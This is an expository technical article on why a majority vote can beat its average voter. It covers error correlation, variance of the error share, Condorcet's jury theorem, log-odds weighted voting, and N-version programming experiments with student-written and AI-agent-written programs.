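# Why voting can beat the average voter: ensemble error, correlation and variance

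## How a vote can be right when its voters are often wrong

A majority vote combines several answers to the same question by choosing the one that most voters gave. Juries decide this way, and so can a group of radiologists who have each read the same X-ray. Some engineers run several versions of a program in parallel and use the majority's answer. In machine learning, where programs learn a task from examples, a collection of programs that vote is called an ensemble. A well-known example is the random forest, in which many decision trees vote. More recently, people have taken votes among neural networks and among the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

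A group that votes can make far fewer mistakes than its members make on average, even though voting only counts their answers and adds no knowledge. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that voters gain accuracy by voting if they err independently and are each right more often than not. Independence is a strong assumption, but voting can help without it. The gain depends on how the voters' mistakes are spread over the questions, which a few definitions make exact.

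A voter is anything that contributes an answer to the count, such as a person, a program, a decision tree, a neural network, or a single sample from a language model. Suppose for now that every question has two possible answers, one of them right, as when a radiologist must choose between "normal" and "abnormal". The mean error is the average of the voters' error rates, weighted if the votes carry weights. It is also the error rate you would get by picking a voter at random for each question and using that voter's answer. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) defines it this second way and uses the name "Gibbs risk", which is standard in PAC-Bayesian learning theory. The vote error is the error rate of the majority vote. A tie counts as an error, a convention the paper adopts to simplify the analysis, though ties cannot happen with an odd number of equal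 votes.

The remaining quantity is the error share, W, the fraction of voters who are wrong on a given question. W may be 0 on an easy question and close to 1 on a question that misleads nearly everybody.

All the later results rest on one fact about W, the proportion of voters who are wrong on a question. The mean error is the average of W over the questions, while the vote error, when there are two possible answers, is the proportion of questions on which W is at least one half. In a grid with a row for each voter, a column for each question and a cross wherever a voter is wrong, the mean error is the fraction of cells with a cross. Counting along the rows gives this fraction as the average of the voters' error rates, and counting down the columns gives it as the average of W. The vote is wrong only in columns where crosses fill at least half the cells. *When are ensembles really effective?*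 (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem in the same terms for any number of possible answers. With three or more answers, the proportion of questions on which W is at least one half is only an upper limit on the vote error, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers and the right answer can then win with less than half the votes.

The vote in effect rounds W to 0 or 1. Where fewer than half the voters are wrong, it rounds W down to 0, so the group gains W on that question compared with a randomly chosen member. Where half or more are wrong, it rounds W up to 1, so the group loses 1 − W. The vote beats its average member exactly when the total gains over all questions exceed the total losses. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (Bax, 2021) proves a related result for panels of odd size drawn at random from a larger pool. Adding two voters to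 a panel lowers its expected error on questions where less than half the pool is wrong and raises it where more than half is wrong, until the panel is so large that the outcome is certain.

### Three voters and ten questions

Suppose three voters answer ten questions and each gets exactly two wrong. Six of the thirty answers are then wrong, so the mean error is 20% no matter which questions each voter misses. The majority vote is wrong on a question when two or three voters get it wrong.

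Suppose three voters answer ten questions and each gets two wrong, an error rate of 20%. If no two voters miss the same question, the two correct voters outvote the wrong one on each of the six missed questions, and the vote's error is 0%. If all three miss the same two questions, the vote misses them too, and its error is 20%, the same as each voter's.

A third arrangement is worse than either. Suppose one voter misses questions 1 and 2, another misses 1 and 3, and the last misses 2 and 3. Two of the three voters are wrong on each of these questions, so the vote is wrong on 30% of the ten questions, although each voter is wrong on only 20%.

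In a fourth case, the voters' errors are independent. Ten questions are too few to show this exactly, because two independent voters with 20% error are both wrong on 4% of questions, or 0.4 of a question in ten. With 125 questions, the counts are whole numbers. Each voter is wrong on 25. All three are right on 64, exactly one is wrong on 48, exactly two are wrong on 12, and all three are wrong on 1. The majority vote is therefore wrong on 13 of the 125 questions, or 10.4%.

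The variance of W is the average squared distance between W and the mean error, so it measures how widely the error share spreads. When no two voters share a mistake, W is 1/3 on six questions and 0 on four, so the variance is 0.6 × (1/3 − 1/5)² + 0.4 × (1/5)², or about 0.027. The table lists the four arrangements in order of variance.

| Where the mistakes fall | Questions with W = 0 | W = 1/3 | W = 2/3 | W = 1 | Mean error | Vote error | Variance of W |
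|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on different questions | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.027 |
| Independently | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 20% | 10.4% | 0.053 |
| Two voters on each of three questions | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 0.093 |
| All on the same two questions | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

The mean error therefore limits the vote error but does not determine it. Three voters with a mean error of 20% give six wrong answers on ten questions. The vote gets a question wrong only when at least two of them do, so it can lose at most three questions, an error of 30%. Bax proved that for an odd number m of voters with mean error p below one half, the largest possible vote error is 2p(1 − 1/(m + 1)). With 101 voters and the same 20% mean error, the maximum is 39.6%, and it approaches twice the mean error as the group grows. Theisen and colleagues consider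 such cases pathological and rare in practice, which seems fair, since they require the wrong voters to form the slimmest possible majority again and again.

A vote can be perfect even when its voters have a high mean error. Germain and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which just under half of the voters are wrong on every question. If 50 of 101 voters are wrong each time, the mean error is 49.5% and the vote is always right.

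The closest precedent for the table is in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, where Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways three classifiers can distribute their successes when each is right on exactly six of ten objects. The accuracy of the vote ranged from 40% to 90%. It was above the individual 60% in 12 arrangements, equal to it in 11 and below it in 5. They note that nobody knows which arrangements are likely in a real experiment, so these counts don't show how often voting helps. When they set the individual accuracy to 80%, as in the worked example, and used 20 or 30 objects, the vote ranged from 70% to 100%, which matches the best and worst rows of the table.

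### What the variance adds

If the mean error is below one half, a small variance helps because W then stays close to its average and seldom reaches one half. The variance depends on how the voters' mistakes coincide. This is usually measured by the error correlation, which is the correlation, over questions, between one voter being wrong and another being wrong. It is 1 for two voters with identical mistakes, 0 for two whose mistakes are independent, and negative when two voters share fewer mistakes than independence would give. For two voters with the same error rate p, it equals (J − p²)/(p(1 − p)), where J is the proportion of questions on which both are wrong.

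The link to the variance takes one step. W is the average of m quantities, each equal to 1 if a given voter is wrong and 0 otherwise. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a term for every pair, and for m voters with the same error rate p and the same pairwise correlation ρ this comes to

Var(W) = p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) contains the same derivation for the number of correct votes, and dividing its result by m² gives the one here. In the worked example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and m is 3. With these values, the correlations in the table's four rows (−0.25, 0, 0.375 and 1) reproduce the four variances.

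*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) shows how much the variance of W can differ among groups of seven classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. This variance, which equals the variance of the proportion that are right, is 0.034 if the classifiers are independent, 0.240 if they are identical, and 0.004 in a group whose members succeed on different objects.

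The variance does not determine the vote error. In the table, the vote error rises with the variance through the first three rows and then drops, from 30% at a variance of 0.093 to 20% at 0.160. Even two groups with the same mean error and the same variance can have different vote errors. In a fifth arrangement, all three voters miss question 1, and each misses one further question that the others get right. Every voter still misses two questions, every pair still shares exactly one mistake, and the variance is 0.093, just as when two voters miss each of three questions. But the vote is now wrong only on question 1, so the vote error is 10% instead of 30%.

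The reason lies in the mistakes that all three voters share. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives an exact identity for three voters from which it follows that

vote error = 3D − 2F,

where D is the proportion of questions on which two voters are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the proportion on which all three are wrong. It is easy to check by counting. A question that exactly two voters miss contributes one wrong pair, and a question that all three miss contributes three wrong pairs although the vote loses it only once, so two of the three must come off. Once the mean error is given, the variance of W for three voters depends on D and on nothing else. F remains free. A unanimous mistake even has something to be said for it, since the third wrong answer does no further harm to the vote, whereas the same wrong answer placed elsewhere might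 have tipped another question.

In two of the 28 arrangements enumerated by Kuncheva and colleagues, every pair of classifiers has the same table of joint successes and failures, and so the same correlation, yet the vote is right on 40% of the objects in one and 80% in the other. Pairwise measurements therefore cannot distinguish the two arrangements. The mean and the variance can still give an upper limit on the vote's error. Leo Breiman published such a limit for random forests in 2001, and other theorists have since worked out more.

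### The average voter and the best voter

The three voters in the example are equally accurate, so a vote that beats their average also beats the best of them. Voters in real groups are rarely equally accurate. The usual claim in the theory of voting is that the vote's error rate is below the voters' mean error rate. Beating the best voter is a stronger claim, because when accuracy varies, the best voter's error rate is below the mean and may be well below it.

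Three independent voters with error rates of 5%, 20% and 35% again have a mean error of 20%. Their majority vote errs on 9.05% of questions, which is less than half the mean error but nearly twice the best voter's error. The vote differs from the best voter only when the other two both disagree with that voter. They correct the best voter on 2.6% of questions and overrule a right answer on 6.65%, so the vote's error rate is 4.05 percentage points higher than the best voter's.

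Kim measured this balance among language models, using every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the strongest member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, in 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and in 0.61% on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. In every trio, a weaker model correctly answered at least one question that the strongest model missed. But the two weaker models overruled a correct answer from the strongest roughly three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a similar result for twelve language models on medical questions, where the vote of all twelve scored 88.0% and the best single model scored 88.3%.

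A majority vote of human experts is sometimes more accurate than the best expert in the group. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, drew random groups from 101 radiologists who had read a set of 182 mammograms. On average, majority decisions found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the group's best radiologist.

Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues tested majority voting on lower-back radiographs in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018). Thirteen raters judged 300 images. Accuracy was measured by Youden's index, which is the proportion of abnormal cases detected plus the proportion of normal cases cleared, minus one. In all 250 simulated groups at each size from three to nine, the majority beat the group's average member. Groups of three also beat their best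 member when their members' scores differed by less than about 0.17, but did worse than that member when the differences were larger. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Kurvers's team found the same dependence on similar ability in more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer.

The weaker claim still matters in practice because the best voter is only useful to someone who knows which voter it is. Kim repeated the comparison as a user would have to make it, choosing the strongest model on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The vote then won in 16.15%, 12.81% and 3.42% of trios, which is still a minority but more often than when the strongest model was picked with hindsight. Kurvers and colleagues recommend combining the ratings when nothing is known about the individual raters. If there is a record of the raters' accuracy, they suggest using it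 to pick the best rater or to form a group of similar ability.

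## 1785: Condorcet's theorem for independent voters

Condorcet published his theorem in his *Essai* of 1785, a book about how likely majority decisions are to be correct. He gave every voter the same probability v (for *vérité*) of judging correctly and the same probability e (for *erreur*) of erring. According to Urken's *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Condorcet wrote repeatedly that v mattered more than any other structural factor in voting.

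*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gave the theorem an influential modern form. An odd number of voters, m, choose by simple majority between two options, one of which is right. All have the same accuracy, p, and so the same error rate, 1 − p. They vote independently, so learning that some of them are right on a question does not change the chance that the others are. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Condorcet jury theorem* adds an assumption that Condorcet left implicit, that a juror is as likely to convict an innocent defendant as to acquit a guilty one.

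On these assumptions, if p is between one half and 1, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If p is between 0 and one half, the accuracy falls towards 0. If p is exactly one half, it stays at one half for every group size.

The accuracy itself comes from the binomial formula. Let k = (m + 1)/2 be the smallest majority and C(m, j) the number of ways to pick j voters out of m. Then the probability that the majority is right is

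P(m) = the sum, for j from k to m, of C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ.

Each term is the probability that exactly j voters are right. For three voters with an accuracy of 0.6, the terms are 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters, majority accuracy rises to 75.3%, and with 101 it reaches about 98%. More accurate voters can reach the same level in much smaller groups. Grofman and colleagues note that thirteen voters with an accuracy of 0.8 have a majority accuracy above 99%.

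If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less accurate as voters are added, because each voter is wrong as often as a 60% voter is right. Three such voters produce a correct majority 35.2% of the time, eleven 24.7% and 101 about 2%. It would be better to ask just one of them, or to do the opposite of what the majority recommends.

Both cases follow from the behaviour of the error share W. Independent voters have an error correlation of 0, so the variance of W is p(1 − p)/m, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. W therefore approaches the mean error, 1 − p. For 101 voters at 60% accuracy, W has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it reaches one half only when it is about two standard deviations above its mean. If the mean error is 0.6, the shrinking variance makes W more likely to exceed one half, so the majority is more likely to be wrong.

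### Adding two voters at a time

The narrowing of W explains what value the accuracy approaches, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy rises at every step. A short argument about close votes proves that.

Voters have to join in pairs to keep the group odd, because an even group can tie. If a tie counts as an error, four voters who are each right 60% of the time are right as a group only 47.5% of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, four voters do exactly as well as three.

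Suppose, then, that m voters have voted, with m odd, and two more arrive. They can change the result only if the first m voters split as evenly as they can, and only if both newcomers vote for the side that is one vote behind. There are two ways this can happen:

- The right answer is losing by one vote and both newcomers are right. The probability is C(m, k − 1) pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵏ × p².
- The right answer is winning by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. The probability is C(m, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)².

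The two counts C(m, k − 1) and C(m, k) are equal, because choosing which k − 1 voters are right is the same as choosing which k are wrong. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves

P(m + 2) − P(m) = C(m, k) (p(1 − p))ᵏ (2p − 1).

The other factors in this product are positive, so it has the same sign as 2p − 1. Adding two voters therefore makes the majority more accurate when p is above one half and less accurate when p is below it. When each voter is 60% accurate, going from one voter to three gains 4.8 percentage points, and the next four pairs add 3.5, 2.8, 2.3 and 2.0 points.

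Condorcet found this increment by comparing the binomial sums for successive group sizes, then used it to find the limit. Starting from a single voter and adding all the increments gives p + (2p − 1)S, where S is the sum of C(2k − 1, k)(p(1 − p))ᵏ over k = 1, 2, 3, …, which is known to equal ½(1/|2p − 1| − 1). If p is above one half, the total is p + ½ − (2p − 1)/2, which is 1. If p is below one half, the ½ becomes −½ and the total is 0. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, nevertheless credit the first formal proof to Laplace, in 1812. Scholars then forgot the theorem until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the mid-twentieth century.

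### How many weak voters it takes

The theorem promises near-certainty even from weak voters, those only slightly more accurate than chance, but the number it takes can be very large. Write a weak voter's accuracy as 0.5 + γ, where γ is the voter's edge over a coin toss. W then averages 0.5 − γ, and its standard deviation is close to 1/(2√m). To hold the vote error to 1%, one half must lie about 2.33 standard deviations above the average of W. Setting γ equal to 2.33/(2√m) and solving for m gives

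m ≈ 1.35/γ².

If each voter has half the edge, the group therefore has to be four times as large to reach the same error. A different target error changes only the constant 1.35.

This estimate treats W as normally distributed, which is accurate for groups of this size but still an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value, gives a guarantee that holds for every m:

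vote error ≤ exp(−2mγ²).

For a vote error of 1%, it requires ln(100)/(2γ²) voters, or about 2.3/γ². This is about 1.7 times as many, with the same dependence on γ.

| Accuracy of each voter | Edge γ | Voters needed for a 1% vote error | Voters needed under Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | about 130 | about 230 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 540 | about 920 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 13,500 | about 23,000 |

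The rate in Hoeffding's bound is nearly exact for weak voters. *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2015) shows that in a large group each extra voter multiplies the vote error by about 2√(p(1 − p)). At 55% accuracy that is 0.99499, and Hoeffding's factor is 0.99501. The bound is still loose because it leaves out a slowly shrinking factor in front of the exponential. With 920 voters at 55%, the true vote error is about 0.1%, while the bound is about 1%.

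Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters, each with an accuracy of 51%, would choose correctly by majority vote with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a reason to doubt the theorem's assumptions, since real electorates make mistakes. They attribute the problem to the independence assumption, which fails whenever voters rely on the same misleading evidence.

### Voters of unequal accuracy

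The assumption that voters are equally accurate is easier to drop. Grofman and colleagues report a generalised theorem that replaces p with the voters' mean accuracy. If that mean stays above one half by a fixed margin as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 1, however unevenly skill is spread. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*.

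In small groups, the voters' average accuracy can be above one half while their majority is right less than half the time, and the reverse can also happen. Three voters with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28 average 0.52, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time, because the two poor voters outvote the perfect one whenever both are wrong. Voters with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0 average 0.48, but their majority is right 51.8% of the time.

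If skill is uneven, equal votes waste information. The best alternative follows from asking which answer makes the observed votes more probable. Suppose one set of voters chooses A and the rest choose B. If A is right, the probability of this pattern is the product of pᵢ over the voters for A and 1 − pᵢ over the voters for B, where pᵢ is the accuracy of voter i. If B is right, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing one product by the other leaves pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) for each supporter of A, divided by the same ratio for each supporter of B. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, A is the better choice exactly when its supporters have the larger total of

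wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

This weight is the log-odds of the voter being right. It is 0 for a voter who guesses and negative for one who is usually wrong, so that voter's vote counts in favour of the other answer. No other way of combining independent votes has a lower error than voting with these weights. The usual reference is Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Grofman and colleagues list earlier versions, including one in William Pierce's 1961 dissertation on redundancy in digital systems. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) uses the same weights to combine expert models.

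*Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) illustrates the gain from weighting votes with five voters whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A strong voter alone is right 90% of the time, but a simple majority is right only 87.7% of the time, because the three weak voters can outvote the two strong ones. Weighting each vote by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right gives a strong voter a weight of 2.20 and a weak one 0.41. The strong voters then prevail when they agree, and the majority of the weak voters decides when they disagree. This weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time.

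Sometimes the best weighted vote simply follows the best voter. For the earlier trio with error rates of 5%, 20% and 35%, whose simple majority did worse than its best member, the weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.62. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 2.01, so they can never outweigh the best one, and the optimal rule is to follow that voter, which gives an error of 5%. In *Are Two Better than One?*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan apply the same comparison to growing groups. Adding two voters is sure to help if their combined weight is greater than that of any existing member. Equal voters with p above one half always pass this test, since they all have the same positive weight.

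A voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy, but the influence of that weight depends on the other voters. In another example of Shapley and Grofman's, three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70 do best to let the most accurate decide alone. If the least accurate voter improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes optimal and is right 71.9% of the time.

Berend and Kontorovich bound the error of the optimally weighted vote by exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (pᵢ − ½)wᵢ over all voters. For a weak voter, wᵢ (in natural logarithms) is close to four times the edge γ, so the voter adds about 4γ² to Φ. One voter at 60% therefore adds about as much to Φ as four at 55%, which is the 1/γ² rule applied to individual voters. The bound remains useful when one voter is almost perfect and far ahead of the rest, whereas Hoeffding's inequality then gives a limit near 0.6 on the weighted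 vote's error, even though the true error is close to zero.

Log-odds weights depend on the voters' accuracies, which in practice have to be estimated from a track record. If a voter has answered three test questions and got them all right, the estimated accuracy is 1 and the weight is infinite. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich replace the log-odds with the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is always finite, and prove a bound that holds even if each voter has answered only one test question. For m voters with the same edge γ over one half, the bound is exp(−8mγ⁴). At 55% accuracy, guaranteeing a 1% error takes about 92,000 voters with these weights and about 920 with a plain majority. The bound may be loose, but the comparison suggests that equal weights are safer than weights estimated from little data, at least among voters of similar skill. Grofman and colleagues also mention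 unpublished work in which optimal weights improved little on a simple majority in large groups. Later theory covers weights learned from data and bounds the error of the resulting vote.

The log-odds rule also needs independence, even if every accuracy is known exactly. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with the same high probability, independently. If that probability is 0.9, each voter has an accuracy of 0.6 to an outsider, so the log-odds weights are equal and the rule is a simple majority, which is right 81% of the time. But one voter is always wrong, so a unanimous verdict must be wrong. A rule that follows the majority when the voters split and rejects a unanimous verdict is right 82% of the time, and no vote with positive weights can match it. The simple majority's 81% is still far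 above the 64.8% that three independent voters of the same accuracy would reach, because these voters are less likely to be wrong together.

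## 1985 to 2003: What happens when voters make the same mistakes

The dependence among Shapley and Grofman's three voters made shared mistakes rarer, but real voters tend to be wrong on the same questions. Much of the theory of such voters comes from software engineering, where people had strong reasons to hope that mistakes would be independent.

Programs contain faults that testing misses. In 1978 Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from the same specification without contact between them. A computer then runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. Two independent versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million, and a majority of three such versions would fail on about three in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*,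 note that the safety rules for airliners are usually taken to mean one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They also calculate that showing with 99% confidence that a program averages 10,000 hours between failures takes about 46,000 hours of testing without a failure. If engineers could multiply the failure rates of several ordinary programs, they could claim far higher reliability than testing can show.

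### Some inputs are harder for everybody

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the multiplication fails even if the teams work in complete isolation. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write a program to a given specification. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the proportion of these programmers whose program fails on input x. It is therefore also the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on x. (Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors. "Difficulty" is the later name.)

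Draw two programs independently and run both on the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), and since neither draw affects the other, both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint error is the probability that two randomly drawn voters are both wrong on a randomly chosen question, so it is the average of θ² over the inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

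joint error = (mean error)² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, only the squared term would remain. A variance is never negative, so randomly drawn programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

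Assuming independence underestimates joint failures much more when failures are rare and a few inputs cause most of them. In a small example by Littlewood and colleagues, with five possible inputs and four possible programs, a randomly drawn program fails 0.58% of the time. If programs failed independently, two would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%. Once one program has failed, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

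The result concerns the average over many draws, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs.

The same reasoning extends to a vote. On a given input x, m randomly drawn programs are independent voters with error rate θ(x), so Condorcet's theorem applies to each input separately. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches one on inputs with a difficulty below one half and zero on inputs with a difficulty above it. An input with a difficulty of exactly one half stays a coin toss, but such inputs should be rare, so the vote error of an unlimited group is essentially the share of inputs whose difficulty is at least one half. The error share W, the fraction of voters who are wrong on an input, settles at that input's difficulty, whereas for Condorcet's voters it settles at the mean error.

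Eckhardt and Lee worked through several invented difficulty functions. In the one they thought most realistic, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The mean error is 0.02%. A vote of five versions cuts this about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the versions failed independently. Getting the error below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

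Voting can also raise the failure rate. If one input in a thousand makes 60% of programs fail and the other inputs make none fail, a single program fails on 0.06% of inputs, a vote of three on 0.065%, and an unlimited vote on 0.1%. In another example, the failure rate falls until there are seven programs and then rises again, because the extra programs help on the moderately hard inputs and hurt on the hardest ones. A vote is guaranteed to be no worse, on average, than a single randomly drawn program if no input makes more than half of the programs fail.

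### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no data from which to estimate a difficulty function. In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported an experiment large enough to test independence directly. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The decision depends on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given size. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each student's program got a different set of tests, so that the same test could not remove a common fault from every version.

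Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and they counted a run as a failure if any result differed from that of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly under 1%. The mean failure rate across the versions was about 0.07%.

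Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* recalculated the number expected if failures were independent and got about 127. Knight and Leveson measured the gap at 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher can't be the whole explanation. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives different answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures were on inputs where the first program also failed. About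 half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. An earlier experiment had already helped to correct the specification, and Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from a lack of clarity in it.

Voting still helped. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that a vote of three versions fails on about 37 inputs per million, averaged over all possible trios, compared with 698 for a single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on only about one input per million, so shared mistakes made the vote more than thirty times worse than independence would suggest. Without the worst version, the improvement falls to 11-fold, because part of the benefit of voting is that it protects the group from its poorest member. Some trios were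 considerably less reliable than some single versions.

At most eight of the 27 versions failed on any one input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, some inputs were hard for many programmers, but none came close to a difficulty of one half. This result is more favourable to voting than you would expect from the failed test of independence, although few projects could pay for 27 versions.

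Avizienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually, without proper development rules, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis and Lyu also pointed to their own study, in which six teams worked under stricter rules and produced only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

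Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, and that these programs failed less often than those of any earlier Los Angeles experiment with published failure rates. One of those experiments had an average failure rate of 27%, though they conceded that its inputs may have been chosen to be hard. Their best argument is that different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics' finding of few identical faults is therefore weak evidence of how often versions fail together, which the Los Angeles study had not tested.

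A later NASA project used 20 versions written by 60 programmers at four universities. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), whose authors include Knight and Kelly, also found that failures were not independent. That settles the question of independence in Knight and Leveson's favour, but leaves open how much voting helps in practice. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a vote of three was between 2 and 64 times as reliable as a single version across the experiment's six operating conditions.

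### The experiment repeated with AI-written programs

Cost had limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical uses, but AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models (including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

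| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a three-version vote, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |

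The AI-written versions failed less often than the students', but majority voting among three of them cut the failure rate only threefold. Of the 17,296 trios, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 averaged 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them must have been wrong on the same few hundred inputs. Ron and colleagues traced most of these failures to one misunderstanding. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

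Since 27 of the 48 versions never failed, a majority vote of all 48 would again have made no mistakes. A misunderstanding shared by a minority of versions often makes a vote of three wrong, because two of the three may have it, but it cannot make the vote of a large enough group wrong.

That experiment covers a single specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, selected to be neither trivial nor out of reach, and programs from twelve mostly older or smaller models. The chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five, which is 43% and 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all the versions came from the same model, the vote achieved about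 a quarter of the possible gain. Their calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, which would appear even among programs written in complete isolation.

### How many independent voters a group is worth

If two voters have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, then by the definition of correlation they both err with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Comparing this with Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that the difficulty function θ has variance Var(θ) = ρp(1 − p). For voters from one population, the correlation between them thus measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the questions.

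Splitting the earlier formula for the variance of W into two parts brings out the same term:

Var(W) = p(1 − p)(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m = ρp(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/m.

The second term of the last expression shrinks as voters join, but the first term does not depend on m. The variance of W therefore never falls below ρp(1 − p), the variance of the difficulty, no matter how large the group is.

For independent voters the variance is p(1 − p)/m. Setting this equal to the variance of a correlated group shows how many independent voters would have an equally variable W:

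effective number of voters = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With an error correlation ρ of 0.1, a group of 101 voters is equivalent to 9.2 independent voters, and a group of 1,001 is equivalent to 9.9. The effective number of independent voters never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

This number describes the variance of W, and it can be a poor guide to the vote error when mistakes are rare. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average error correlation between two versions is only about 0.02, so three versions are worth 2.9 independent ones. Yet their vote failed more than thirty times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently. With p near 0.0007, p² is about 0.5 in a million and ρp is about 13 in a million, so even this weak correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures.

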